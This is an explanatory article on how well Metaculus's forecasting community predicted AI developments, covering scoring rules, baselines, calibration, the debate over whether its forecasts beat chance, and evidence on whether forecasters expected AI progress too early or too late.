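# Exploring Metaculus's AI Track Record: how well a forecasting community predicted AI

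## What did Metaculus measure, and how?

*Exploring Metaculus's AI Track Record* examines how well an online community of forecasters predicted developments in artificial intelligence. Metaculus (2023), the platform that hosts the community, published the analysis on 30 May 2023 and edited it on 20 March 2024. The analysis scores the community's forecasts on 152 questions about AI whose answers were already known. It responds to a claim that the forecasts on yes-or-no questions were "near chance", or hardly better than a coin flip.

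Metaculus's own employees scored its forecasts. Peter Mühlbacher was its research scientist, and Peter Scoblic was its director of nuclear risk. Metaculus also posted the analysis on the EA Forum, an effective altruism discussion site, where it credited a third employee, research analyst Will Aldred. A reader there noted the "obvious conflict of interest" and asked for the data and code so that others could reproduce the results. The author who had written the code pointed to Metaculus's public data interface. He said the code was part of a larger project and "a bit of a mess", but offered to send it or to clean it up and publish it.

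### The platform and its two aggregates

The physicist Anthony Aguirre, the astrophysicist Greg Laughlin and the data scientist Max Wainwright launched Metaculus in 2015. Anyone can sign up and forecast by stating a probability, which stands until the user changes or withdraws it, or until the question closes. According to Metaculus' *Less Noise, More Truth*, users compete for leaderboard places, medals and some cash prizes, but unlike traders in a prediction market, they buy no shares and stake no money.

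Every question has resolution criteria, which are written rules for deciding the answer. Metaculus compares them to a legal contract. Administrators apply the rules and announce the resolution, the platform's decision on how the question turned out. If the facts remain unclear or the wording does not cover what happened, the administrators declare the question ambiguous or annul it, and nobody receives a score.

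The relevant questions are either binary or continuous. A binary question resolves yes or no, and users answer with a single probability. For example, "Will the US unemployment rate stay above 5% through November 2021?" resolved no. A continuous question asks for a number or date, and users answer by spreading probability over a range. One asked when the World Health Organization would next declare an international health emergency, which it did on 23 July 2022. Some ranges have open ends, so users can also put probability on answers outside them. A question about when SpaceX's Super Heavy booster would fly had a range ending on 29 March 2022, and it resolved simply as later than that date.

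The analysis scores two ways of combining users' forecasts, rather than individual users. The Community Prediction is a median that gives recent forecasts more weight. If three equally weighted forecasts are 80%, 60% and 20%, the median is 60% and the mean is 53%, so an outlier has less effect on the median. The weights grow as $e^{\sqrt{n}}$, where $n$ numbers the users from the oldest standing forecast to the newest. With a hundred users, the newest forecast counts about nineteen times as much as the fiftieth. A Metaculus employee points out in *wisdom of the crowd vs the best of the best of the best* that the weights depend only on the order of the forecasts, not their dates. New forecasts can therefore outweigh old ones within days on a busy question, while a forecast on a quiet question can keep most of its influence for months.

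The Metaculus Prediction was the more elaborate aggregate. It gave more weight to users with better past performance, using a reputation score that rose or fell each time a question resolved, depending on how many points a user had earned relative to others. It then "extremised" the result, pushing it towards 0 or 1, on the theory that crowds tend to be too cautious. The exact algorithm was proprietary, so this aggregate is harder for outsiders to rebuild than a median. Metaculus deprecated the aggregate in November 2024.

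### Scoring a yes-or-no forecast

For binary questions, the analysis uses the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, with yes counted as 1 and no as 0. A 70% forecast scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it doesn't. The overall score is the average over all questions. Lower is better, with 0 meaning total confidence in the right answer every time and 1 meaning total confidence in the wrong one every time.

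To read a number between those extremes, it helps to know what ignorance scores. Someone who always says 50% misses by 0.5 whatever happens, and so gets exactly 0.25 on every question. Mühlbacher and Scoblic take this as their baseline, the score of a forecaster who uses no knowledge of the question. Someone who instead picks probabilities at random, with every value from 0 to 1 equally likely, does worse. When the answer is no, the score is $p^2$, and its average over the whole range is

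$$\int_0^1 p^2\,dp = \tfrac{1}{3}.$$

When the answer is yes, the score is $(1-p)^2$, which has the same average. Random guesses are very close to the right answer as often as they are very far from it, but squaring makes the bad misses raise the average score more than the lucky hits lower it.

The Brier score is also a proper scoring rule, which means forecasters can expect their best score by stating what they really believe. Many natural-looking rules are not proper. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* gives the example of a rule that awards points equal to the probability a forecaster gave to the correct outcome. If the question is whether a fair die will land on six, a forecaster who gives the honest answer of about 17% scores 0.72 points on average under this rule, while one who exaggerates and says 5% scores 0.80.

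With the Brier score it does not, and the algebra is short. If a forecaster believes the chance is $q$ but says $p$, the expected score is

$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q).$$

The term $(p-q)^2$ is how much worse a forecaster's expected score gets when they report something other than their belief, and it is zero only when $p = q$. For the die, reporting one's belief gives an expected score of 0.139, while answering 5% gives a worse score of 0.153. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) traces the idea to Glenn Brier, who in 1950 was the first to look for a rule that a dishonest forecaster could not "play".

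### Why good calibration can go with a bad score

The remaining term, $q(1-q)$, does not go away however honest or well informed the forecaster is. It is 0.25 for an event with a 50% chance, 0.21 at 30% or 70%, and 0.09 at 10% or 90%. Forecasts are well calibrated if the stated probabilities match how often events happen, so that events given 70%, for example, happen about 70% of the time. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster will average 0.25 if every event is a toss-up, the same as someone who knows nothing.

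Calibration can also come cheaply. Picture a town where it rains on half of all days, and three forecasters who work there:

- Anna says 50% every day. Her calibration is perfect, and her score is 0.25.
- Ben can read the sky. On half the days he says 90%, and it rains on nine in ten of them. On the other half he says 10%, and it rains on one in ten. His calibration is perfect too, but his score is 0.09.
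- Carla reads the sky as well as Ben does, but she rounds her forecasts to 100% and 0%. Her score is 0.10.

Waghmare and Ziegel show such differences by splitting an average score into miscalibration minus discrimination plus uncertainty. Uncertainty is the difficulty of the problem for someone who knows only the overall frequency of rain, and it is 0.25 for all three forecasters. Discrimination measures how well the forecasts separate likely cases from unlikely ones. It is zero for Anna and 0.16 each for Ben and Carla. Miscalibration measures the mismatch between the probabilities and the frequencies, and it is 0.01 for Carla and zero for the other two. On a calibration chart alone, Anna would rank above Carla, although Carla's forecasts are far more useful for deciding whether to carry an umbrella.

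A middling Brier score can come from poor judgement or from hard questions, so comparing scores across different sets of questions is risky.

### Which questions counted as AI

Mühlbacher and Scoblic used the resolved questions that Metaculus had filed under at least one of four headings. One covered AI and machine learning as a branch of computer science, two near-duplicates covered AI as a branch of computing, and the last contained the question series "Forecasting AI Progress".

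| | Questions | Forecasts | Users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary | 64 | 10,497 | 2,052 |
| Continuous | 88 | 13,683 | 1,114 |

The analysis scores an aggregate of about 160 forecasts per question, so each question gives only one result. The sample sizes for judging whether a good or bad average is luck are therefore 64 and 88 questions. The effective sample sizes may be a little smaller, since forecasts on questions about the same technology or company can easily turn out well or badly together.

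The questions covered much more than the abilities of AI systems. Some concerned capabilities, including the arrival of a "weak" form of general AI, and some concerned technical details of the hardware that AI needs. Others asked about funding for AI laboratories, company strategy, AI-related laws, export bans, the adoption of AI in society, or how popular a field of research would become. The headline scores pool all these questions, although forecasting an export ban calls for political judgement, and someone can be good at that but poor at predicting when a machine will pass a test.

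The sample also leaves out questions that were still open in May 2023, such as any about the world in 2040, so it leans towards questions that resolved within a few years of being asked.

### Scoring a forecast that keeps changing

An aggregate forecast on Metaculus changes whenever somebody forecasts, so there is no single probability to score. The analysis scores the forecast at every moment from the first prediction until the question closes, and averages those scores over time. Metaculus gives the example of a question that is open for three days, with one forecast at the start and a second after one day. The first forecast stands for one day and gets a weight of 1/3, and the second stands for two days and gets 2/3. If the first forecast was 60%, the second was 90%, and the event happened, the two Brier scores are 0.16 and 0.01, and the question's score is 0.16 × 1/3 + 0.01 × 2/3 = 0.06.

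Averaging scores over time seems sensible because it includes the early period, when a forecast is most useful and hardest to get right. Scoring only the last forecast would make the platform look better, because the answer is often almost public by the final day. But an average combines forecasts made at very different times before the answer was known. A score of 0.06 could come from a steady forecast of about 75%, or from a poor start followed by quick improvement.

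Questions that can resolve early complicate time-averaged scoring. For example, "Will a new human land on the Moon before 2030?" can resolve yes at any time, but no only at the end. If scoring stops when the event occurs, a user can do well by forecasting close to 100% at first, when the only possible resolution is yes, and dropping later. Metaculus prevents this in its users' scores by averaging over a question's whole scheduled life and entering zeros for the time after an early resolution. The formula in the 2023 analysis averages only up to the close, so the time-averaged figure is not quite as proper as the Brier score it is built from. The practical harm is probably small, because the score did not yet exist when users made their forecasts and nobody was trying to game it.

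### Scoring a whole distribution

Continuous questions need a different measure, since the forecast is a curve and not a single number. The analysis uses the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, which amounts to the Brier score applied many times over. First, rescale the question's range to run from 0 to 1. Then pick any threshold $x$ on it and ask a yes-or-no question: will the answer be at or below $x$? The curve already implies a probability for that, written $F(x)$, and the Brier score can grade it. Do this for every threshold and take the average:

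$$\text{CRPS} = \int_0^1 \left(F(x) - \mathbf{1}\{o \le x\}\right)^2 dx,$$

where $o$ is the outcome and the bracketed term is 1 when $o$ is at or below $x$ and 0 otherwise. As with the Brier score, lower is better.

The natural picture of ignorance is a flat forecast that spreads probability evenly over the range, so that $F(x) = x$. Its CRPS works out at $o^3/3 + (1-o)^3/3$. Compare it with a bolder forecast that puts everything, evenly, between 0.4 and 0.6:

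| Forecast | Outcome 0.5 | Outcome 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Spread over 0 to 1 | 0.083 | 0.243 |
| Spread over 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.017 | 0.367 |

The bold forecast scores 0.067 better if the outcome lands in the middle and 0.123 worse if it lands at 0.9. A near miss hurts its score much less than a distant one. If the outcome were 0.65, just outside the bold forecast's range, its score would be about 0.117.

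Always saying 50% scores 0.25 on any binary question, but the table shows that the flat forecast scores anywhere from 0.083 to 0.333, depending on where the outcome falls. The baseline for continuous questions therefore has to come from the actual outcomes in the sample. Because of the rescaling, scores also depend on how wide a range the question's author chose. A forecast that names a single value and misses by 10 units gets a CRPS of 0.1 on a range of 100 units and 0.01 on a range of 1,000. Mühlbacher and Scoblic call Brier scores and CRPS "roughly comparable", and this dependence is one reason the comparison is only rough.

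Both measures square the error, which removes its sign, so neither can show whether forecasters expected AI progress too early or too late.

Metaculus bases its users' scores on the log score, which is the logarithm of the probability (or, on continuous questions, the probability density) that a forecast gave to the actual outcome. Higher scores are better. The log score is also proper, but it penalizes overconfidence much more heavily. Moving from 99% to 99.9% on a binary question gains 0.009 if the event happens and loses 2.3 if it does not.

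## Were the forecasts better than chance?

The dispute over whether the AI forecasts beat chance began in March 2023, when Grilo (2023) reported in *Exploring Metaculus' community predictions* that the Community Prediction had an average Brier score of 0.126 on all binary questions, but 0.237 on those in the "Artificial intelligence" category. Predicting 50% on every question scores 0.25, so Grilo concluded that the AI forecasts did "close to randomly". Grilo also noted that other categories contained AI questions, and that the Metaculus Prediction did much better in the same category, scoring 0.168.

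Two months later Metaculus rejected the description "near chance" without naming the person it was answering. Grilo's analysis doesn't use that phrase, but it does include the disputed figure of 0.237. In *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, a post for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, Prieto (2023) also describes the Metaculus analysis as a response to Grilo's.

### The results, and why 0.237 became 0.207

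Mühlbacher and Scoblic found these average scores, where lower is better:

| Questions and measure | Community Prediction | Metaculus Prediction | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 binary (Brier score) | 0.207 | 0.182 | 0.25 |
| 88 continuous (CRPS) | 0.096 | 0.103 | 0.172 |

They objected that the figure of 0.237 came from "only a small subset" of the AI questions. That overstates it, since Grilo's category held 46 of the 64, but the choice of questions explains most of the difference. *Metaculus’ predictions are much better than low-information priors* (Grilo, April 2023) listed the scores by category from Metaculus's track record page. The 46 questions averaged 0.234 and all 64 averaged 0.210, so the other 18 must have averaged about 0.15. Nothing in the category labels suggests why those 18 would be easier, and with so few questions their lower average could be luck. The average for all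 64 is the better figure to use because it rests on more questions.

A rough outside check also gave the Community Prediction a score close to the one Metaculus reports. For the March analysis, Grilo downloaded the history of each forecast, scored it at evenly spaced dates, and published the code and the spreadsheet. The score for the AI category was 0.230, compared with 0.237 on Metaculus's page.

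The two sources disagree more about the Metaculus Prediction. Grilo gives it a score of 0.160 on 64 AI questions in April, while Mühlbacher and Scoblic give it 0.182 in May. It's unclear why these scores differ when the two sources nearly agree about the Community Prediction. Grilo's table also lists 0.182 as the Metaculus Prediction's score one tenth of the way through the questions' lives, but that may be a coincidence.

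### What would chance score?

People in this debate meant different things by "chance". *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10* (Leong, 2023) drew attention to the platform's forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI) on the day Grilo's first analysis appeared. Guy Raveh commented that such forecasts "aren't more reliable than chance". Another reader, Gabriel Mukobi, asked which baseline Raveh meant, since spreading probability evenly over all future years would obviously do worse. Raveh meant that the forecasts were no more informative than flipping a coin to choose between two periods, and said there was no default distribution to compare them with.

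For binary questions there are at least some natural candidates, such as random probabilities or a constant 50%. Mühlbacher and Scoblic used both, and wrote that the resulting scores of 0.333 and 0.25 were 57% and 19% worse than the community's. (With 0.207 the figures are 61% and 21%. They seem to have rounded to 0.21 first.)

Grilo added a harder test, the base rate. In the "Artificial intelligence" category 36.5% of the binary questions resolved yes. Someone who knew that and nothing else could say 36.5% every time and score

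$$0.365 \times 0.635^2 + 0.635 \times 0.365^2 = 0.232.$$

This is slightly better than the Community Prediction's 0.237 in that category. The comparison is a little unfair to the community, because nobody knew in advance that the share would be 36.5%.

The April analysis removed the hindsight with Laplace's rule of succession, an old formula for estimating a probability from a short record. When a question opened, Grilo counted the questions that shared a category with it and had already resolved, and forecast

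$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number resolved yes}}{2 + \text{number resolved}}.$$

The rule gives 50% with no record and 33% after three yeses out of ten. On 56 AI questions it scored 0.248, practically the same as always saying 50%. In the "Artificial intelligence" category alone it scored 0.271, which is worse than always saying 50%. A forecaster who knew nothing about AI but had Metaculus's records at the time would therefore have scored about 0.25. With a lucky guess at the base rate, the same forecaster could have scored 0.232.

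### The argument from calibration

Mühlbacher and Scoblic's main defence was that a good forecaster can easily get a score like 0.207. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster has an expected score of $p(1-p)$, which is worse than 0.207 when the event's probability $p$ is between about 29% and 71%. If many AI questions were that uncertain, nobody could have done much better. They suspected that AI questions are intrinsically harder than most.

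A reader questioned the idea of an event's "true probability", since someone with all the relevant information could predict even a coin toss. One author agreed that it was "a somewhat silly term" but kept it for convenience. The objection matters here because, if difficulty depends on what the forecaster knows, a question can look like a toss-up simply because the crowd lacks information.

The Metaculus Prediction scored 0.182 on the same questions, using forecasts from the same users, so a better score than 0.207 was possible. In Grilo's April table, the two aggregates have similar scores across all topics, at 0.127 for the Community Prediction and 0.122 for the Metaculus Prediction, but their AI scores are far apart, at 0.210 and 0.160. Users' AI forecasts apparently contained useful information that a simple median did not capture.

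AI questions also seem harder, since even the Metaculus Prediction did worse on them than on other topics. Base rates explain little of this. Across all topics, 34% of binary questions had resolved yes, so a constant forecast of 34% would have scored 0.224, close to the 0.232 for AI. (Metaculus has also given the share of "no" answers in its main feed as 70%, which would make the figure 0.21.) The community told likely events from unlikely ones well enough to improve greatly on a constant forecast on other topics, but only slightly on AI.

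Mühlbacher and Scoblic then checked calibration. They compared the Community Prediction with the share of questions that resolved yes, and drew a 50% confidence interval around each share. If the forecasts are calibrated, about half the intervals should include the forecast probability, and about half did. But 64 questions are too few for a precise test. If they were split into ten groups, for example, each group would hold about six questions, and a 50% interval would extend roughly 14 percentage points either way.

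Exploring Metaculus's AI Track Record also reports a simulation that treated the average Community Prediction on each question as the real chance of a yes. The simulation drew random outcomes for all 64 questions, scored the forecasts against them, and repeated this many times. The forecasts in the simulation were perfectly calibrated by construction, yet they did worse than the real score of 0.207 nearly a quarter of the time. The real score was a bit worse than a calibrated crowd would typically get, but well within the range expected from luck.

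"Exploring Metaculus's AI Track Record" concludes from this that if the data can't rule out perfect calibration, nobody can say the community was near chance. This doesn't follow, because a forecaster can be both perfectly calibrated and exactly at chance, as Anna was when she said 50% every day in the rain example. The simulation tests whether the crowd was overconfident. Testing the claim about chance requires calculating how often a crowd that knew nothing would score 0.207.

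### What 64 questions can show

Suppose there are 64 independent questions, each with a forecast of either 30% or 70%. A forecast on the correct side of 50% scores 0.09, and one on the wrong side scores 0.49.

If the crowd had made confident guesses at random, half of them would have leaned the right way and the average score would have been 0.29. The standard error, the typical amount by which luck moves the average, is 0.025. The crowd's score of 0.207 is more than three standard errors better, so luck is a very poor explanation.

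In this example, if the forecasts are calibrated, 70% of them lean the right way. The average score is then 0.21, very near the crowd's real score of 0.207, with a standard error of 0.023. The crowd's real score is better than the 50% baseline of 0.25 by slightly under two standard errors, and better than Grilo's base-rate benchmark of 0.232 by about one. In the example, seven more questions going the wrong way would have raised the crowd's score to the 50% baseline, and four would have raised it to Grilo's benchmark.

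The evidence is weaker still because real questions are not independent. If the 64 questions were only as informative as 32 independent ones, the gap to 0.25 would shrink to 1.3 standard errors. The evidence for the Metaculus Prediction is stronger. The same kind of calculation, with calibrated forecasts of 24% or 76%, puts its score of 0.182 about 2.4 standard errors below 0.25 and 1.8 below the base-rate benchmark.

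The Community Prediction on binary questions probably did beat chance, but Mühlbacher and Scoblic's description of it as "far better than 'near chance'" is too strong. Grilo's "near chance" was fair for the figure it described, since 0.237 on 46 questions is within one standard error of 0.25, the score expected from chance.

A forecaster would also score 0.210 by saying 54.2% on every question that resolves yes and 45.8% on every question that resolves no. Grilo made this comparison and thought that replacing 50% with numbers like these would seldom change a decision. The comparison may make the forecasts look less useful than they were, because calibrated forecasts of 30% and 70% also score 0.21. The difference between a 30% and a 70% chance of an export ban, for example, would matter a lot to a chip company.

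In late 2019 and early 2020, Metaculus also ran a separate forecasting series on AI progress for a mix of its top forecasters and AI safety experts. Prieto reports an average log score of 0.246 on the 23 binary questions that had resolved. If the score uses base-2 logarithms and gives 0 for always saying 50%, calibrated forecasts of about 22% and 78% would get the same average, and their Brier score would be 0.17. That looks better than the main community's result, though 23 questions are very few.

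### Were the continuous forecasts better?

Mühlbacher and Scoblic also claimed that forecasters did better on continuous questions than on binary ones. The raw scores, 0.096 for continuous questions and 0.207 for binary ones (lower is better), can't establish this, because a forecaster who knows nothing would also score better on continuous questions, at 0.172 against 0.25. Many of the thresholds that go into the CRPS are easy. For example, hardly anyone will be badly wrong about whether the answer lies in the bottom 1% of the range.

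A fairer comparison is how far each aggregate reduced the baseline score:

| | Binary | Continuous |
|---|---|---|
| Community Prediction | 17% | 44% |
| Metaculus Prediction | 27% | 40% |

The claim still holds, but the continuous baseline may be much easier to beat. Suppose the top score on a test marked from 0 to 100 is 80 today and turns out to be 85 a year from now. A flat forecast over that range gets a CRPS of 0.206. Someone who looks up today's score and puts all the probability on 80 gets 0.05, a 76% improvement that requires no insight into AI. A baseline that assumed no change, or continued the recent trend, would be a better test of skill, but Mühlbacher and Scoblic didn't include one.

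At least against the flat baseline, luck is not a plausible explanation for the community's better score. *Exploring Metaculus's AI Track Record* used a bootstrap, which means repeatedly drawing 88 questions at random from the 88 in the sample, allowing repeats, and recalculating the average each time. The community's average was 0.172 or worse less than 0.1% of the time. The bootstrap treats the questions as independent, but even halving the effective sample size would leave the gap above two standard errors.

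Prieto was less impressed by the forecasts in a later tournament, which had 69 resolved questions, some of them probably also in Metaculus's sample. Prieto wrote that the Metaculus Prediction "narrowly beats chance" there, even though the tournament offered prize money. About 70% of the forecasts did better than a flat forecast when the question closed. The average log score was 0.701, compared with 2.17 for all continuous questions on the site. In base 2, this means that the typical forecast gave the right answer about 1.6 times the probability density of a flat forecast, compared with 4.5 times across the site.

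In the comments under Prieto's post, Mühlbacher disputed the word "narrowly" with an example about dice. A perfect forecaster knows the probability of each sum of two dice, while a flat forecast gives every sum from 2 to 12 the same probability. The flat forecast gives more probability to 2, 3, 4, 10, 11 and 12 than the perfect one does. Those sums come up a third of the time, so the perfect forecast does better on only two rolls out of three. A success rate of 70% is therefore compatible with excellent forecasting. Mühlbacher also pointed out that many of the tournament's questions had closed more than a year before they resolved, which is unusual on Metaculus and makes the comparison with the rest of the site unfair. Prieto accepted both points, but had assumed that a flat forecast was the best available starting point for these questions.

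### CRPS, the log score and the two aggregates

On continuous questions, the Community Prediction did better than the more elaborate Metaculus Prediction by both CRPS and log score. Its CRPS was 0.096, compared with 0.103 for the Metaculus Prediction (lower is better), and its log score was 0.969, compared with 0.842 (higher is better on Metaculus). One author of the analysis considered the two roughly on par by CRPS, but saw a clear advantage for the Community Prediction by log score.

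Overconfidence explained this. On the continuous AI questions where the community did worst, it had put too much probability in the wrong part of the range, and extremising made the Metaculus Prediction even more confident. The CRPS is already poor in such cases and can't get much worse, because it never exceeds 1, whereas the log score can keep falling without limit. For example, if extremising cuts the density at the right answer from a tenth of the flat forecast's density to a hundredth of it, the CRPS may barely change, while a base-2 log score falls by another 3.3 points.

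The author didn't think either measure was simply better. The log score depends only on the density at the actual answer, which is appealing in theory but probably adds noise in practice, while the CRPS uses the whole curve. Either way, the Metaculus Prediction's adjustments came with better scores on yes-or-no questions about AI and worse scores on questions about dates and quantities, where the crowd was already overconfident.

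## Did forecasters expect AI progress too early or too late?

A Brier score squares each error, so it can't show whether forecasters expected too much progress or too little. Metaculus deferred on this question to Charles Dillon, a forecaster who had sorted its AI questions by direction in July 2021. It added that too few questions had resolved since then to tell whether his conclusions had changed.

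Dillon, a volunteer for the research group Rethink Priorities, collected 259 open and resolved AI questions. For binary and numeric questions, he used the Community Prediction from a quarter of the way through each question's lifetime, before the answer became obvious. He reversed the scale where necessary so that the same end always meant faster progress.

### Fewer events than the community expected

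Of the resolved binary questions, 41 asked whether some development would happen by a given date. The community's probabilities for these questions add up to about 17.5 expected developments, but only 11 happened. If the forecasts were calibrated and the questions independent, 11 or fewer would happen 2.5% of the time.

The questions probably weren't independent, because a slow year for AI would affect many of them at once. Dillon therefore treated 2.5% as a lower bound. If the 41 questions were only as informative as about 20 independent ones, the probability would be between 5% and 10%. He also repeated the calculation using the 25th percentile of users' forecasts instead of the median. These more cautious forecasts implied 13.7 developments, which would make 11 or fewer unsurprising, with a probability of 25%.

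The Brier score gave no hint of any of this. It was 0.2027, and a perfectly calibrated crowd making the same forecasts would have expected 0.2032. Expecting too much can even improve the score. Take ten questions with a forecast of 30% each. If three events happen, as forecast, the average score is 0.21. If only one happens, the forecasts were far too high, but the score improves to 0.13, because most of the forecasts were at least on the right side of 50%. (A forecast of 10% would have scored 0.09.)

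All 41 questions ran for less than a year, and half ran for 77 days or less, so "too soon" here means expecting things to happen within a few months when they didn't. Dillon had found a similar tendency on questions with longer horizons, so forecasters may generally overestimate the chance that something happens on schedule, and did not necessarily believe that AI in particular was moving fast.

Forecasts on the numeric questions showed no bias in either direction. Of 16 questions with a clear bearing on the speed or safety of AI, eight resolved on the faster or less safe side of the forecast and eight on the other side. But the community was overconfident in both directions, since only two answers fell between the 25th and 75th percentiles of the forecast distribution, where about eight should have. If the forecasts were calibrated and the questions independent, two or fewer would fall in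 that range about 0.2% of the time.

Both of the answers inside the middle half were counts of papers on a topic, which forecasters can get roughly right by extending a trend. Other questions depended on factors that had little to do with AI research. One forecast was far off because Bitcoin mining drove up the price of graphics processors (GPUs). In other cases, a result didn't improve, apparently because nobody had tried to improve it, or someone met a question's technical conditions but hadn't submitted the work to a journal, which the question also required.

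### Why resolved date questions look early

Dillon's data also included 41 questions asking when something would happen. Seven had resolved, six of them before the community's median date and five of those before the 25th percentile. This appears to contradict the binary results, since it suggests that AI progress came much faster than forecasters expected.

Selection can produce the same pattern even when forecasts are perfectly calibrated. For example, ten questions might open at the start of 2021, each about an event that will happen in a different year from 2021 to 2030. Forecasters can't tell which event will happen when, so for each question they spread their probability evenly over the ten years, with the median at the end of 2025. By the end of 2022, only two questions have resolved, both years before the median. The other eight are missing from the sample because their events haven't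 happened yet, and no question can resolve later than the median until 2026.

To get round this, Dillon went back to all 41 date questions, open ones included, and compared the chance the community had given each of resolving by then with what had happened:

| Chance of resolving by then | Questions | Resolved |
|---|---|---|
| 75% or more | 5 | 2 |
| 50% to 75% | 2 | 1 |
| 25% to 50% | 4 | 1 |
| Under 25% | 30 | 3 |

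The first three rows imply at least 5.75 resolutions, and there were four. This slightly suggests that forecasters expected events too soon. According to comments on one question in the top row, it should already have resolved yes, which would raise the count to five. The bottom row doesn't help answer the question because Dillon had only the quartiles of each forecast. Thirty questions would imply 0.3 resolutions at 1% each, but six at 20% each.

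Delays in resolving questions also made the sample smaller. A man who had written many of the open questions about AI told Dillon that he meant to resolve up to 40 overdue ones within weeks, but 18 months later he hadn't. Dillon's results rest on 64 resolved questions, so another 40 could easily have changed them. He found weak evidence that the community expected AI developments too soon, and advised against drawing confident conclusions about timelines from it.

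### Faster test scores, slower hardware

Two years later, Prieto examined whether forecasters had expected progress too early or too late in a prize tournament that Open Philanthropy had commissioned from Metaculus. By June 2023, 69 of its 111 questions had resolved. Their horizons ranged from six months to more than six years, so they tested longer-range forecasts than Dillon's binary questions did. Prieto used the Metaculus Prediction from when each question closed.

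The method was to see where the true value fell in the forecast distribution. Suppose forecasters put 90% of their probability on next year's top score in some test being below 80 points, and the score turns out to be exactly 80. The true value is then at the 90th percentile of the forecast, and progress was faster than forecasters thought likely. A single case like this means little, since it ought to happen now and then. Over many questions, though, a good forecaster's true values should be spread evenly, with a tenth of them below the 10th percentile, half below the median, and so on. If they bunch near the top, the forecasts were too low. (Where a lower number meant faster progress, Prieto reversed the scale.)

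Over all 69 questions, the true values were spread about evenly across the forecast ranges, and a statistical test found no sign that the forecasts leaned high or low. However, this was because errors on different subjects roughly cancelled out. Forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks, the standard tests that researchers use to compare AI systems. They overestimated the growth of computing power and the number of papers in subfields of machine learning. They also slightly overestimated economic indicators, such as the market value of technology companies, but the error was small enough that it could have been luck.

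The overestimates were often large. When a forecast was too high, the true value was more likely to be below the forecast's 10th percentile than between its 10th and 50th. If the forecasts were well calibrated, four times as many values would fall between the 10th and 50th percentiles as below the 10th.

Prieto noted that the split is consistent with AI improving surprisingly fast on well-defined tests while its effects on the world lag behind, but saw several problems with this explanation. Some of the computing questions concerned the TOP500, a list of the world's fastest supercomputers, which mostly run numerical simulations and have little to do with training AI. Counts of new papers over six months may depend more on when conferences are held than on how fast a field is growing. The largest errors on computing questions came from a jump in GPU prices, which Prieto attributed to supply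 problems after the pandemic and demand from cryptocurrency miners, neither of which was likely to last.

Mühlbacher asked Prieto how much of the pattern might be a statistical artefact. Prieto was about 80% confident that Metaculus had underestimated benchmark progress so far. But Prieto didn't assume that the underestimation would continue, because forecasters had probably learned from it.

Mühlbacher's other objections, about the two dice and the questions that closed long before they resolved, concerned how well the forecasts scored, not whether they expected progress too early or too late. He expected time-averaged scores to give different numbers but a similar overall picture. Prieto replied that Metaculus itself uses a flat baseline to set the zero point of its log score.

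Prieto also checked Metaculus's separate series from 2019 and 2020. Neither its binary questions nor its 11 continuous ones showed a bias toward expecting progress too early or too late, but with so few questions, only a very strong bias would have been visible.

### Did other forecasters underestimate AI too?

Later evidence comes from other groups of forecasters, so it can't establish how well Metaculus's community did, but it can show whether those groups also underestimated benchmark progress.

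They weren't. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies forecasting methods, brought together 169 people for a tournament on threats to humanity. Some were experts in the relevant fields, and others were "superforecasters", people with excellent records in earlier forecasting competitions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025 and found that both groups had underestimated AI progress. The institute's summary, *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, lists the probabilities they had given to what actually happened:

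| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Scores on all three benchmarks were well above what forecasters had anticipated, which suggests that they expected progress too late. The low probabilities they gave to the actual outcomes don't prove this by themselves, since someone who thinks five ranges of scores are equally likely will give 20% to whichever comes up. Better language models drove these three results and the olympiad result, so the four are closer to one big surprise than to four separate ones. The olympiad question is also subject to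 a selection effect because it asked for a year. If AI systems had needed until 2030, the question would still have been open when the institute did its count, and so would have been left out.

The same people overestimated progress in climate technology. The median superforecaster thought that direct air capture plants would remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year by 2024, and the median expert thought 0.60 million. The real figure was 0.01 million. Since these forecasters didn't underestimate every technology, their underestimate of AI needs an explanation specific to AI.

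The superforecasters and the experts were about equally accurate across all 38 questions. Individual accuracy was almost uncorrelated with views on long-term risk, so the results are little help in deciding whose long-term forecasts to trust.

A more bullish group did better on benchmarks. At the end of 2024 the publication AI Digest invited people to forecast AI's progress over the following year, and 421 did. Most had found the survey through social media or a newsletter, and half expected machines to do every job better and more cheaply than humans by 2030. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, compared their median forecasts with the results:

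| | At the time of forecast | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks; human experts = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (everyday computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7bn | $16bn | $30.4bn |
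| Americans naming technology as the top national problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

Some of these medians make the forecasts look more accurate than they were. The median forecast of 40% for FrontierMath was nearly perfect, but it combines forecasts made before and after OpenAI announced its o3 model. The announcement came while the survey was open, and the best reported score jumped from 2% to 24%. The median forecast was about 30% below the final result before the announcement and about 10% too high afterwards.

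Some respondents seem to have thought that labs would avoid publishing high scores on Cybench, since skill at hacking invites scrutiny. But they expected companies to work hard to raise their SWE-bench Verified scores, which the companies liked to advertise, and guessed too high on that benchmark.

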